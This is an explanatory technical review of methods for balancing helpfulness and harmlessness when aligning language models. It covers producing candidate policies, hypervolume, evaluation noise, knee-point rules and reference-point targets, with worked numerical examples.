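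One test of RACO used BeaverTails and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 compared the answers with those from an ordinary weighted DPO loss, giving priority to harmlessness. With equal weights, RACO won 64% of comparisons on the Qwen base model and 59% on the Gemma base model. On the versions that their developers had already fine-tuned, it won 51% and 49%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 83 prompts, and if so, even the 59% could be due to chance. RACO's clearest advantage for the fine-tuned models was at unequal weights. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, it won 64% on Qwen but 48% on Gemma. On Gemma, it won 55% when helpfulness had the larger weight.

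## How are candidate policies produced and compared?

A developer who trains one model must choose the balance between objectives before seeing the alternatives. Alternatively, the developer can produce several policies, score them, and choose one afterwards. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, recommend this when preferences are unknown or hard to express in numbers. This approach helps only if at least one of the policies balances the objectives well.

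### Measuring a set by its hypervolume

Researchers often compare sets of policies by their *hypervolume*, which is an area when there are two objectives. They pick a reference point that is no better than any candidate, draw a rectangle from it to each candidate, and measure the total area covered, counting overlaps once. A dominated policy adds no area because its rectangle lies inside another one.

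Measured from the nadir point (0, 0), the five candidates cover a total area of 0.652. B covers 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.450, C adds a strip of 0.68 × (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.102, and D adds 0.50 × (0.85 − 0.65) = 0.100. A and E add nothing because their rectangles have no area.

The extremes count for nothing here only because of where the reference point is:

| Set | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (−0.1, −0.1) | Reference (−1, −1) |
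|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.652 | 0.862 | 3.652 |
| B, C, D | 0.652 | 0.837 | 3.402 |
| A, B, E | 0.450 | 0.660 | 3.450 |

With the most distant reference point, the set A, B and E has a higher hypervolume than the set B, C and D, although B is the only balanced policy in the first set. Such distant reference points can easily occur. *Which Preferences to Train On?* sets the reference at the lowest score that any compared method gets on each objective, minus a tenth of the range. If one rival policy scored −0.82 on both objectives, the reference would move to (−1, −1) for every method. A high hypervolume can therefore come from good balanced policies or from a wide spread, and a developer has to look at the individual points to tell which.

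### One model per weight

The simplest way to produce a set of candidate policies is to repeat training with different weights on the objectives. Zhou and colleagues developed MODPO, whose loss appeared earlier, to reduce the computation this takes. MODPO trains the reward model for the second objective only once, then does one run per weighting, each using about as much computation as ordinary DPO. Training a model on safety data took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. For long answers to factual questions, it took 9.4 GPU hours instead of 34.0. With simulated preferences on the safety data, MODPO's front was at least as good overall as reinforcement learning's, though reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because refusing is an easy strategy to find.

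The developer still has to decide which weights to use. Evenly spaced weights can bunch the policies together, as in the earlier example where harmlessness equals 1 − h^1.1. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, treat the weight as a dial that moves a point along the front at an uneven speed. If s(w) is the distance the point has traveled when the dial reaches w, then

Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1)

is the fraction of the front it has covered. To get policies at equal distances, the developer uses the weights at which Φ equals 1/N, 2/N and so on. In the example, three evenly spaced policies between the two ends need weights of 0.491, 0.507 and 0.517, and their helpfulness is about 0.27, 0.52 and 0.76.

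For a single prompt with a KL penalty, counted as part of both objectives, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly:

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂) / β

The variance is over the policy's responses at that weight. A small change in weight therefore has the most effect while the policy still produces a mix of responses that favor different objectives, and little effect once nearly all its responses favor the same one.

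For a real model the front is unknown, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains each model briefly, and measures the distances between the scores of neighboring models. It then shifts the weights to even out these distances and continues training the same models. This requires the scores to change smoothly with the weight, because no weight gives scores inside a jump such as the one between D and B.

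Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness. Both methods had the same training budget:

| Measure | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in gaps (standard deviation / mean) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap / smallest gap | 5.89 | 2.93 |

The spacing improved considerably. Hypervolume rose by less than its standard deviation between test batches, which was 0.31 for even weights and 0.35 for SURF. Each batch had only 64 prompts.

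Spacing the models evenly along the front also isn't ideal for someone who wants a balanced policy, since some of them will fall on parts of the front that a limit on the exchange rate would exclude. SURF can target other positions, so a developer could concentrate the models in the middle.

### Merging specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper method. They trained one specialist per objective from the same starting model and then averaged the parameters:

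θ = λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂

Two training runs give any number of candidates, one for each λ. The method assumes that a merged model does at least as well on each objective as the same average of the specialists' scores, and that the merged models lie on the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues proved that both assumptions hold approximately in a simplified setting that is plausible when the specialists' parameters stay close together.

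Their experiments with LLaMA-7B supported this. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, which they confusingly also call hypervolume. Lower is better. On news summaries, merging scored 0.367 and training one model for each weight scored 0.340. On Reddit summaries, merging scored 1.176 and training one model for each weight scored 1.186.

Later tests have been less favorable to merging. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on dialogue and had another language model rate the answers. One specialist scored 3.57 for helpfulness and 8.71 for harmlessness, and the other scored 5.79 and 8.47. Under the first assumption, a merge with balanced weights should have scored at least the averages, 4.68 and 8.59, but it scored 4.03 and 8.33. Ratings of single answers varied by about two points, so the smaller shortfall, in harmlessness, may be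 noise. In Jiang and colleagues' summarization test, merging reached a hypervolume of only 0.75.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) points to a mismatch between the weights a user wants and the merging coefficients that would deliver them. Its method lets the mixture vary by prompt and by layer, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good mixtures. It then builds its set of candidates by repeatedly adding the one that increases hypervolume most, so the reference point used to compute hypervolume can affect which candidates are kept.

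### Reusing models trained at nearby weights

Merging can also fill the gaps between models trained at different weights. Tsoi and Dönmez, whose conflict measurements appeared earlier, tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B. They trained models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then tried two ways to cover the targets halfway between them. The first used the nearest trained model, choosing the one with the lower weight because both neighbors were equally close. The second averaged the two neighbors' adapters (small sets of added parameters that hold the fine-tuning). They compared both methods with a model trained directly at the target.

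Each cell below shows a model's helpfulness reward and then its harm cost, each minus the directly trained model's value. Higher reward and lower cost are better.

| Target weight | Lower neighbor | Merged | Upper neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.0, −4.9 | −0.7, −2.8 | +1.2, −0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.3, −3.4 | +0.2, −1.2 | +1.2, +0.3 |
| 0.5 | −1.0, −2.1 | +0.1, +0.1 | +1.0, +1.9 |
| 0.7 | +0.9, −0.7 | +1.5, +0.3 | +2.3, +1.2 |
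| 0.9 | +1.1, −0.2 | +2.1, +0.4 | +3.7, +1.2 |

With 0.5 excluded, nearest-model selection differed from the direct model by an average of 1.06 on reward and 2.32 on cost. Merging differed by 1.11 and 1.18. Selecting from only three trained models (0, 0.5 and 1) was worse, with differences of 2.01 and 2.79.

Selection did badly because it chooses a model by its weight, regardless of its scores. Every target was halfway between two trained weights, so the tie rule always picked the lower neighbor. At 0.1, the lower neighbor's cost was off by 4.9 and the upper neighbor's by 0.4. Picking whichever neighbor had scores closer to the target's overall would have cut the average cost gap from 2.32 to 0.41 and left the reward gap almost unchanged, at 1.09. Both gaps are smaller than those for merging. But this method requires knowing the target scores, so it only suits a developer who can specify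 the levels of helpfulness and harmlessness to aim for.

Merging failed for a different reason. Every merged model scored between its two neighbors, but the directly trained model sometimes scored outside that range. At 0.7 and 0.9, it was less helpful than either neighbor, and at 0.1 it was more harmful than either.

Direct training may not have been the right standard, because at weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, one of the neighbors dominates the directly trained model. At 0.7, for example, the lower neighbor is both more helpful and less harmful, so a developer would do better to use it. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so luck in training could explain these results. They recommend direct training when the exact behavior at a weight matters, but a developer would be wise to compare the new model with the ones already trained.

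### Putting the weights in the prompt

A single model can also take the objectives' weights as an input. MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request and rewards the response with the matching weighted sum. Changing the percentages then gives a new candidate without further training. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model lists some if all the weight is on helpfulness. It adds advice about laws and licenses if the weights are equal, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness.

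The result depends on which weights the model is trained on. Earlier methods fixed the distribution of these weights in advance, but no single distribution works for every combination of objectives. The MAESTRO team tried three fixed distributions. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness.

MAESTRO changes the distribution as training goes on. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter αᵢ per objective. If both parameters are 1, all weightings are equally likely. Larger values favor balanced weights, and values below 1 favor the extremes. Each round of training has three steps:

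1. The model answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution. Each answer gets a return R, the weighted sum of its approximate ranks within the batch on each objective. Using ranks keeps an objective with large numbers from dominating.
2. For each objective, MAESTRO averages (R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]) over the batch, where R̄ is the mean return. It calls the result gᵢ and multiplies αᵢ by exp(−η · gᵢ), where η sets the step size.
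3. The model trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution.

If answers with an unusually high weight on harmlessness have below-average returns, gᵢ for harmlessness is negative and its αᵢ goes up. Training then emphasizes harmlessness more often.

MAESTRO's designers describe this as moving toward the preferences that the model serves worst, but a low return doesn't always mean that the model serves a preference badly. With policies A to E, the best possible weighted sum is 1.00 at either end of the weight range and only 0.69 at a weight of 0.467. Even a model that reached the best possible sum at every weight would have its lowest returns in the middle, so MAESTRO would tend to train there, which is a useful bias for someone looking for a balanced policy.

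The results below are for LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| Method | Hypervolume | Return at worst-served weight | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups (merges specialists trained on skewed mixtures) | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context (puts target rewards in the prompt) | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
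| Panacea (puts the weights in the model's layers) | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven weights took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods when the team rescored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on, so it is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of the original reward models. It had no clear advantage on summarization, where its hypervolume was 1.478, with a standard deviation of 0.111 between seeds, and Bone Soups reached 1.470.

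### Training a set of policies together

HaM, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, trains several policies at once to maximize their joint hypervolume. For two policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), measured from zero, the area is

a₁ · b₁ + a₂ · b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂)

The last term subtracts the overlap, so a second policy adds little if it resembles the first. B and D together score 0.450 + 0.425 − 0.250 = 0.625, while two copies of B score 0.450.

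The exact formula for K policies sums over every subset of them, so the computation roughly doubles with each additional policy. Mukherjee and colleagues used five policies, which share the whole network except its last layer and together take up about as much memory as one model. HaM scores a policy by the log-probability it gives to the responses in a dataset, weighted by their rewards and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because these scores are not average rewards, HaM spreads the policies' rewards out only indirectly.

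The experiments compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with separate training on five weighted sums, using OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For helpfulness and harmlessness, HaM's front dominated both alternatives on the small model but only the weighted sums on the large one. When all methods got further training on generated responses, no front dominated another on the small model.

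These fronts are hard to interpret because Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted each policy's average on each cluster as a separate point. Part of the spread therefore comes from differences between prompts, and a developer who deploys one policy for all requests can't pick the best point from each cluster.

### How noise distorts the front

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and a bad estimate can make a dominated policy look optimal. For example, the sixth policy from the first section scores (0.60, 0.60) and is worse than C (0.68, 0.65) on both objectives. If the scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the developer tests each policy on 64 prompts, the standard error is 0.4/√64 = 0.05 for each score and about 0.07 for the difference between two policies. C then scores higher on helpfulness in 87% of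 evaluations and on harmlessness in 76%. If the errors are independent, C scores higher on both in only 66%, so in about one evaluation out of three, the sixth policy appears to beat C on at least one objective. With 1,000 prompts per policy, this happens less than 1% of the time. Testing both policies on the same prompts usually helps too, because some of the noise cancels out.

The problem gets worse with more candidates. Suppose a developer has twenty policies with the same true scores as C. With a standard error of 0.05, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 = 3.6 of them will look undominated. The highest estimated helpfulness will be about 0.77 and the highest estimated harmlessness about 0.74. The developer sees a front with several tradeoffs, but there is no real tradeoff among these policies and none is as good as it looks. The estimated hypervolume is too high for the same reason. Zhou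 and colleagues tested their models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only results that were on a front. This favors lucky scores, though for all the methods they compared.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on the error in hypervolume when a set of K policies with J objectives is scored on B examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

J · K · √(log(J · K/δ) / (2B))

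For two objectives, five policies and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 26,500 examples to guarantee an error below 0.1. HaM was trained with batches of eight, for which the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 5.8. That guarantee isn't useful, because the hypervolume itself can't exceed 1, though the true error is probably much smaller than this worst case.

A simple remedy is to score the most promising candidates again on new prompts and choose between them using only the new scores. This requires more testing, which can already be the bottleneck. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) identifies slow and noisy evaluations as a limit on how many merged models anyone can try. Testing on new prompts doesn't show whether another training run with the same weights would do as well. That matters when comparing training methods, but much less to a developer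 who will deploy the tested model itself.

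## Can a knee point identify a balanced policy?

A developer who has trained and scored several policies still has to pick one. Operations researchers have devised rules for choosing from the shape of the Pareto front alone, by locating a *knee point*, where the front bends sharply. *Finding Knees in Multi-objective Optimization* (Branke, Deb and colleagues, 2004) describes knees as points where a small improvement in one objective would cause a large deterioration in at least one other, and argues that they are the most interesting points on a front. At an extreme tradeoff, by contrast, a small sacrifice in one objective brings a large gain in another.

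Among the five candidates, B looks most like a knee. Moving from B to A gains only 0.10 in helpfulness and loses 0.50 in harmlessness. The case is weaker toward D, because moving there from B gains 0.35 in harmlessness and loses 0.40 in helpfulness, close to an even trade. So it matters how one measures the bend, and Giovannelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted.

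### Distance from the line between the extremes

Das (1999) proposed a rule that starts from the policies that are best on a single objective. With two objectives, these define a line, and with three, a plane. The knee is the policy that lies farthest beyond it. If y is a policy's list of scores, the distance is

d(y) = n · (y − e)

where e holds the scores of any one of the single-objective optima, and n is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the plane and points toward better scores.

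Among the five candidates, the single-objective optima are A (1, 0) and E (0, 1). The line through them is helpfulness + harmlessness = 1, so a policy's distance from the line is the sum of its two scores minus 1, divided by √2. The scores sum to 1.40 for B, 1.35 for D and 1.33 for C, which gives distances of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.23. B is the knee because it is farthest from the line.

*Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this knee as the point that improves most on a linear interpolation between the extremes. With language models, a developer could reach any point on that line by sending each request to A or E at random, so a policy's distance from the line measures how much it improves on random routing.

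Because n and e are the same for every candidate, the policy with the greatest distance also has the greatest value of n · y. Das's rule is therefore a weighted sum whose weights come from the end points, and for these candidates the weights are equal. Like any weighted sum, it can never select C. One advantage it has over a limit on the exchange rate is that stretching a scale doesn't change which policy it selects. If harmlessness ran from 0 to 5, the line from A to E would stretch along with the scores, and B would still be the farthest from it.

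### Angles, weights and exchange rates

*Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2020) reviews most of the other definitions. Two come from Branke and colleagues. The first is the *reflex angle*, the outer angle between the two lines that join a policy to its neighbors on the front. An angle above 180° means the front bulges outward at that policy. The angle is 224° at B, 211° at D and 166° at C, so B is again the knee.

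This rule works only with two objectives, since policies have no natural left and right neighbors when there are three objectives. It also depends heavily on which neighbors exist. Suppose the developer trains one more policy at (0.88, 0.53), almost the same as B. The bend at B is then split between two policies, with angles of 202° and 205°, and D becomes the knee.

Deb and Gupta proposed the *bend angle* to make the measurement less local. It compares the slopes toward two points that can be farther away. If these points are A and E, the outer angle is 230° at B, 223° at D and 217° at C, and the new policy does not change the choice. This definition is also limited to two objectives. Deb and Gupta also described *edge knees*, which behave like knees but lie near one end of the front.

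Branke and colleagues' second measure is *expected marginal utility*. For a weight w on helpfulness, let U(x, w) be policy x's weighted sum. The measure is

EMU(x) = average over w from 0 to 1 of max(0, U(x, w) − U(x′, w))

where x′ is the best of the other policies at that weight. At each weight, only the best policy gets any credit, equal to what the developer would lose if that policy disappeared and the runner-up had to replace it. The result is 0.020 for B, 0.017 for E, 0.009 for D, 0.008 for A and zero for C.

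B ranks first, but E, the policy that is never useful, ranks second. At weights close to zero, E is much better than any alternative, so removing it would make a large difference. If the developer adds the near-copy of B, removing B makes very little difference because the copy can replace it, and the rule selects E. Without B and its copy, the rule would select A. Li and colleagues describe a later version that distinguishes knees in the interior of a front from those at its edge. The measure works with any number of objectives, but it separates the candidates less well as the number grows.

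Li and colleagues also summarize the idea as picking the policy that is best for the largest number of weights, which is a different calculation. B is best for 37% of the weights between 0 and 1, D for 24%, E for 23% and A for 17%. Adding the near-copy cuts B's share to 23.3%, barely ahead of E's 23.1%.

Rachmawati and Srinivasan's measure uses exchange rates directly. It divides a policy's total gains over an alternative by its total losses, then takes the lowest such ratio across all alternatives. With two normalized objectives, this equals 1 divided by the policy's smallest M in the first section's table. B has the highest value (1.14), followed by D (0.88) and C (0.68). The measure also works with more objectives, but it adds gains and losses across all of them, whereas Geoffrion's definition compares objectives in pairs.

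Li and colleagues' own method, KPITU, compares two policies by their *trade-off utility*. It divides each difference in scores by the range of that objective, then adds the gains and subtracts the losses. The definition treats gains and losses separately, but a step in one of the paper's proofs simplifies the total to the difference between the two policies' normalized sums. The overall winner is therefore the policy with the highest equally weighted sum of normalized scores. Another rule in the review picks the policy with the smallest total shortfall from the ideal point, which is the same policy when the objectives are equally important.

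KPITU is useful because it compares each policy only with its neighbors on the front. A policy counts as a local knee if no neighbor has a higher sum. B and D both qualify, because C lies between them and has a lower sum than either. The developer then gets a shortlist of two, with B first.

Giovannelli and colleagues' *sensitivity knee*, based on the verbal description of a knee, is the point that minimizes the largest change in the objectives caused by a small move along the front. With two objectives, this favors a point where both change at the same rate, which gives the front a slope of −1. On a smooth front that bulges outward, the equal-weighted sum is also highest there. The formula extends to any number of objectives, but it requires derivatives of the objectives and assumptions about convexity, so it doesn't apply to a finite list such as A to E. On a front without a bulge, the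 sensitivity knee can be at the boundary.

The table below compares the rules that do apply to the list, before and after the developer adds the near-copy of B.

| Rule | Three or more objectives? | Choice among A to E | Choice with the near-copy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the plane | Yes | B | Near-copy |
| Reflex angle | No | B | D |
| Bend angle, measured to A and E | No | B | B |
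| Expected marginal utility | Yes | B | E |
| Worst exchange rate | Yes | B | Near-copy |
| Trade-off utility | Yes | B | Near-copy |

All six rules choose B from the original list, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the distance rule and trade-off utility perform the same calculation here. The same overlap appears in Li and colleagues' experiments, which tested KPITU against five other rules on artificial problems with 2 to 10 objectives. KPITU had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 44 of 54 problems with a single knee, but the distance rule and the shortfall rule often had exactly the same error. The designers of the test problems also built in the knees, so a low error shows that a rule finds a known bulge, not that a decision maker would want the policy there.

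### Changing how harmlessness is scored

Rescaling an objective linearly doesn't change which policy the distance rule chooses, but rescaling it nonlinearly can. If the developer squares every harmlessness score, the policies keep their order on both objectives and none becomes dominated. But B's sum falls to 1.15, C's to 1.10 and D's to 1.22, so D becomes the knee.

Squaring could easily come from an ordinary decision about measurement. Suppose the harmlessness score is the share of responses that are safe, and that unsafe responses occur independently. The square is then the chance that two responses in a row are both safe. A developer who scores longer conversations gets a different knee from the same models:

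| A conversation is harmless if | B | C | D | Knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its one response is safe | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.35 | B |
| both of its responses are safe | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.22 | D |
| all five of its responses are safe | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.94 | None |

Each number is the sum of a policy's helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum is always 1.00 for both A and E. In the last row, every other policy has a sum below 1.00 and so lies inside the line between A and E, which means the distance rule finds no knee.

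C can also be the knee. If harmlessness scores of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85 are rescaled to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80, B and D each have a sum of 1.30 and C has a sum of 1.38. This scale would suit someone who thinks the difference between 0.50 and 0.65 matters most.

With reward models, the developer usually has no strong reason to prefer one scale over another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, equal increases in reward produce unequal increases in win rate, so plotting the same front in win rates instead of rewards can put the knee at a different point. Normalizing the scores doesn't help, because it changes only where a scale starts and ends.

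### Choosing the end points

The distance rule also depends on which extreme policies the developer trained. Without A, the line runs from B to E and D becomes the knee. Without E, it runs from A to D and B stays the knee. It is odd that A, which nobody would deploy, affects the choice between B and D, which are both models somebody might deploy.

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp therefore propose replacing the single-objective optima with what they call *non-extreme individual minima*. (They write for problems in which lower scores are better.) The replacement for the most helpful policy is the most helpful one that stays within the limit L on the exchange rate. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp find these points in three steps:

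1. Optimize each objective alone. The results give estimates of the ideal and nadir points.
2. Use these to normalize the objectives.
3. Optimize each objective again, this time with a small weight on every other objective.

The small weights come from tilting a line or plane by an angle α. For each unit of weight on the main objective, every other objective gets a weight of tan α. The maximum of a weighted sum can't have an exchange rate above the ratio of its weights, so the new end points satisfy L = 1/tan α. An angle of 3° gives a limit of about 19. In the researchers' numerical tests, the limit seems not to depend on the number of objectives, which is explained by every other objective having the same weight.

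For L = 3, the tilt is about 18° and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Policy B has the highest weighted sum when helpfulness has the larger weight, and policy D has the highest when harmlessness does. B and D therefore replace A and E as the end points.

The procedure needs at most two optimizations per objective. That takes little compute for many engineering problems, but for language models each optimization is a training run. Three objectives would take up to six runs, and finding the knee could take a seventh. The guarantee also holds only if each run gets close to its maximum, which often doesn't happen with language models.

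The researchers tested the end points on their heating and ventilation problem, which has three objectives. The plane through the ordinary optima produced weights of −0.02, 0.97 and −0.01. A negative weight rewards a policy for getting worse on an objective, and the resulting "knee" was a dominated point. Raising the negative weights to zero would not have helped, because the method would then have returned the optimum of the second objective alone. With the non-extreme end points, the weights were 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, and the researchers describe the solution as a balanced tradeoff. (The large middle weight partly reflects units. At the failed knee, the second objective had a value of about 4 and the others had values of around 3,000.)

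Honesty could cause the same failure in a language model, because it conflicts with the other objectives less than they conflict with each other. Suppose the best policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have normalized scores of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7, 1). The plane through them is

helpfulness + harmlessness − 0.4 · honesty = 1

A fourth policy at (0.68, 0.68, 0) lies well beyond this plane, so the distance rule would choose it, even though the honest policy is better on all three objectives. Either removing dominated policies first or using the new end points would avoid this particular mistake. With L = 3, each objective in turn gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2, and the honest policy has the highest weighted sum every time.

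With A to E, however, the new end points, B and D, give the developer no interior knee. Only C lies between them, and it is on the inner side of the line that joins them. After rescaling so that B is (1, 0) and D is (0, 1), C scores 0.45 and 0.43, which add up to less than 1. B and D are tied at a distance of zero.

Some versions of the rule would still choose C. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses a knee to choose among candidate samples for estimating an engineering system's reliability. Its formula measures each point's distance from the line, regardless of which side the point is on. This makes no difference on a front that bulges outward throughout, but with B, C and D the formula would select C, at the bottom of the dent.

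### Gentle bends and noisy scores

Giovannelli and colleagues report an objection from Deb and Gupta, who found that most methods return a point somewhere in the middle of the front, whether or not it has a significant tradeoff. For example, the distance rule picks the midpoint of a quarter circle even though the curve bends equally everywhere.

On an almost straight front, a tiny change in shape can move the knee a long way. The earlier example with harmlessness equal to 1 − h^1.1 has its knee at (0.39, 0.65). Swapping the two objectives moves the knee to (0.65, 0.39), yet the two fronts never differ by more than 0.015 in harmlessness at the same helpfulness. That is much less than the standard error of 0.05 in the earlier example with 64 test prompts, so a developer could not tell which front the models were on. Plaut's trained agents would pose this problem because their results lay close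 to a straight line.

Noise can change which policy is the knee even among the five candidates, because B leads D by only 0.05. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.05 and the end points are exact, B is identified as the knee in about 59% of evaluations. With 1,000 prompts per policy, this rises to about 97%.

*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) describes how researchers chose neural networks that predict chemical reactions, balancing accuracy against speed. They considered automating the choice but picked a network near each knee by hand, because automated methods can be sensitive to sampling noise and small changes in the front. The fronts also varied in scale and curvature across networks and datasets, which made it hard to define one rule for all of them. Choosing by hand lets someone notice when a front has no clear knee, but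 it doesn't make the measurements more accurate.

### Do knees avoid the need for preferences?

The case for knees is strongest when nobody can state preferences in advance, or when there are too many candidates to inspect. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp note that fronts with more than three objectives are nearly impossible to visualize, and that some control systems must choose faster than a person could. Developers choosing a model for release normally have time to look at the options themselves. Li and colleagues suggest using knees to narrow a long list to a few policies for a decision maker to inspect. They also call computing knees controversial when there are only two objectives, since the decision maker can simply look at the graph.

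Li and colleagues go further and argue that a decision maker with no prior preferences will favor the knee. But any knee rule must include some preference to choose a point. The distance rule gives the full range of helpfulness, from 0 to 1, the same value as the full range of harmlessness. B is better than D only for someone who values a point of helpfulness at 0.875 points of harmlessness or more. A developer worried about biological weapons would probably value helpfulness less than that, and should choose D or even E.

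B is the most likely to be the best choice if every weight from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, because it is best over the widest range of weights. But if the developer is sure only that harmlessness matters at least as much as helpfulness, the weight on helpfulness lies between 0 and 0.5. B is then best over 7% of that range, compared with 46% for E and 47% for D.

Even when a developer knows nothing about the right weights, some reasonable rules don't select B. One such rule minimizes how far the chosen policy could fall below the best one once the right weights become known. In the worst case, B and D each fall short by 0.50 and C falls short by 0.35, so this rule selects C. Of the three policies, C is the only one that the distance rule can never select on the original scale.

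A knee is therefore better seen as a default than as a neutral answer, and it is a reasonable default when the score ranges are meaningful. For example, a developer might set 0 at the lowest harmlessness that anyone would consider releasing and 1 at the level beyond which further gains hardly matter, and do the same for helpfulness. Weighting those ranges equally would then be a judgement that the developer had made and could defend. If the ranges instead come from the best and worst models in the pool, the weighting depends on which models training happened to produce.

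### Knees and language models

Nobody appears to have published a method that uses a knee point to choose an aligned, merged or partly trained language model. Some related work produces fronts without selecting one model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evolutionary algorithms that approximate the front, from which practitioners then select a tradeoff. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* reports a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons on merges of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B models. *AP-BMM* (2025), which trades the capability of merged models against their cost, also compares methods by hypervolume and by how evenly the models are spaced, but neither measure identifies which model a developer should deploy.

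In the closest work on alignment, *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), adapters for Mistral-7B were evolved and scored on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The algorithm keeps 32 adapters at a time, changes and combines them over 50 generations, and gives priority to those that are undominated and far from the others on the front. A separate archive divides the space of scores into 1,000 cells and keeps at most one adapter in each. Runs ended with an average of 187 adapters. *EvoPref* classifies 34% of these as helpfulness-dominant, 28% as safety-dominant and 38% as balanced.

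The single safety-focused model was the adapter with the highest harmlessness among those that met a minimum level of helpfulness. This selection rule does not consider where the front bends. The model responded safely to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 91.2% for EvoPref's main result. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, was slightly lower, at 74.8% versus 75.5%.

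A knee rule would be a natural way to choose among the roughly 70 adapters in the balanced group of an archive like this, but the scores may be too noisy for it. The honesty score came from 100 questions, so an adapter that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With dozens of candidates, the one farthest from the plane could easily be there by luck. A developer would have to score the leading adapters again on new questions and check whether the same one still wins when harmlessness is measured per conversation instead of per response.

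## Do target levels and floors work better than weights?

A knee rule picks a policy without using anyone's preferences. Many developers have rough preferences, though, and may find them easier to state as levels than as weights. For example, they might want a model to answer 90% of ordinary requests and refuse 95% of dangerous ones. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki argues for levels using the example of a supermarket shopper. The shopper buys what is on a list (milk, sugar, bread, a shirt for a son), then extras if there is money left, rather than weighing bundles of goods against each other.

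Operations researchers use such levels in two main ways. A *reference point* is a set of targets, one per objective, and the developer searches for the policy that best matches them. A *floor* is a minimum that one objective must reach before the developer improves another.

### The reference-point method

The method scores each policy with an *achievement function*. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, gives several versions, and a simple one is

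min wᵢ · (yᵢ − tᵢ) + ε · Σ wᵢ · (yᵢ − tᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the policy's score on objective i and tᵢ is the target, so yᵢ − tᵢ is the surplus over the target (negative if the policy falls short). The factors wᵢ put the objectives on a common scale, and ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. The minimum and the sum run over all objectives. The best policy is the one whose smallest surplus is largest, and the sum mostly serves to break ties.

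The scores of A to E already share a scale, so every wᵢ can be 1. The table shows each policy's surpluses on helpfulness and harmlessness for two sets of targets:

| Policy | Surplus over (1.00, 1.00) | Smallest | Surplus over (0.60, 0.80) | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40, −0.80 | −0.80 |
| B | −0.10, −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30, −0.30 | −0.30 |
| C | −0.32, −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.08, −0.15 | −0.15 |
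| D | −0.50, −0.15 | −0.50 | −0.10, 0.05 | −0.10 |
| E | −1.00, 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.60, 0.20 | −0.60 |

Targets of (1.00, 1.00) select C, which no weighted sum can do. Targets of (0.60, 0.80) select D.

No policy reaches either set of targets, but the method also works when a policy does reach the targets. With targets of (0.60, 0.60), C has surpluses of 0.08 and 0.05, and the method still selects it. The smallest surplus is now positive, so the developer knows the targets were low enough to exceed.
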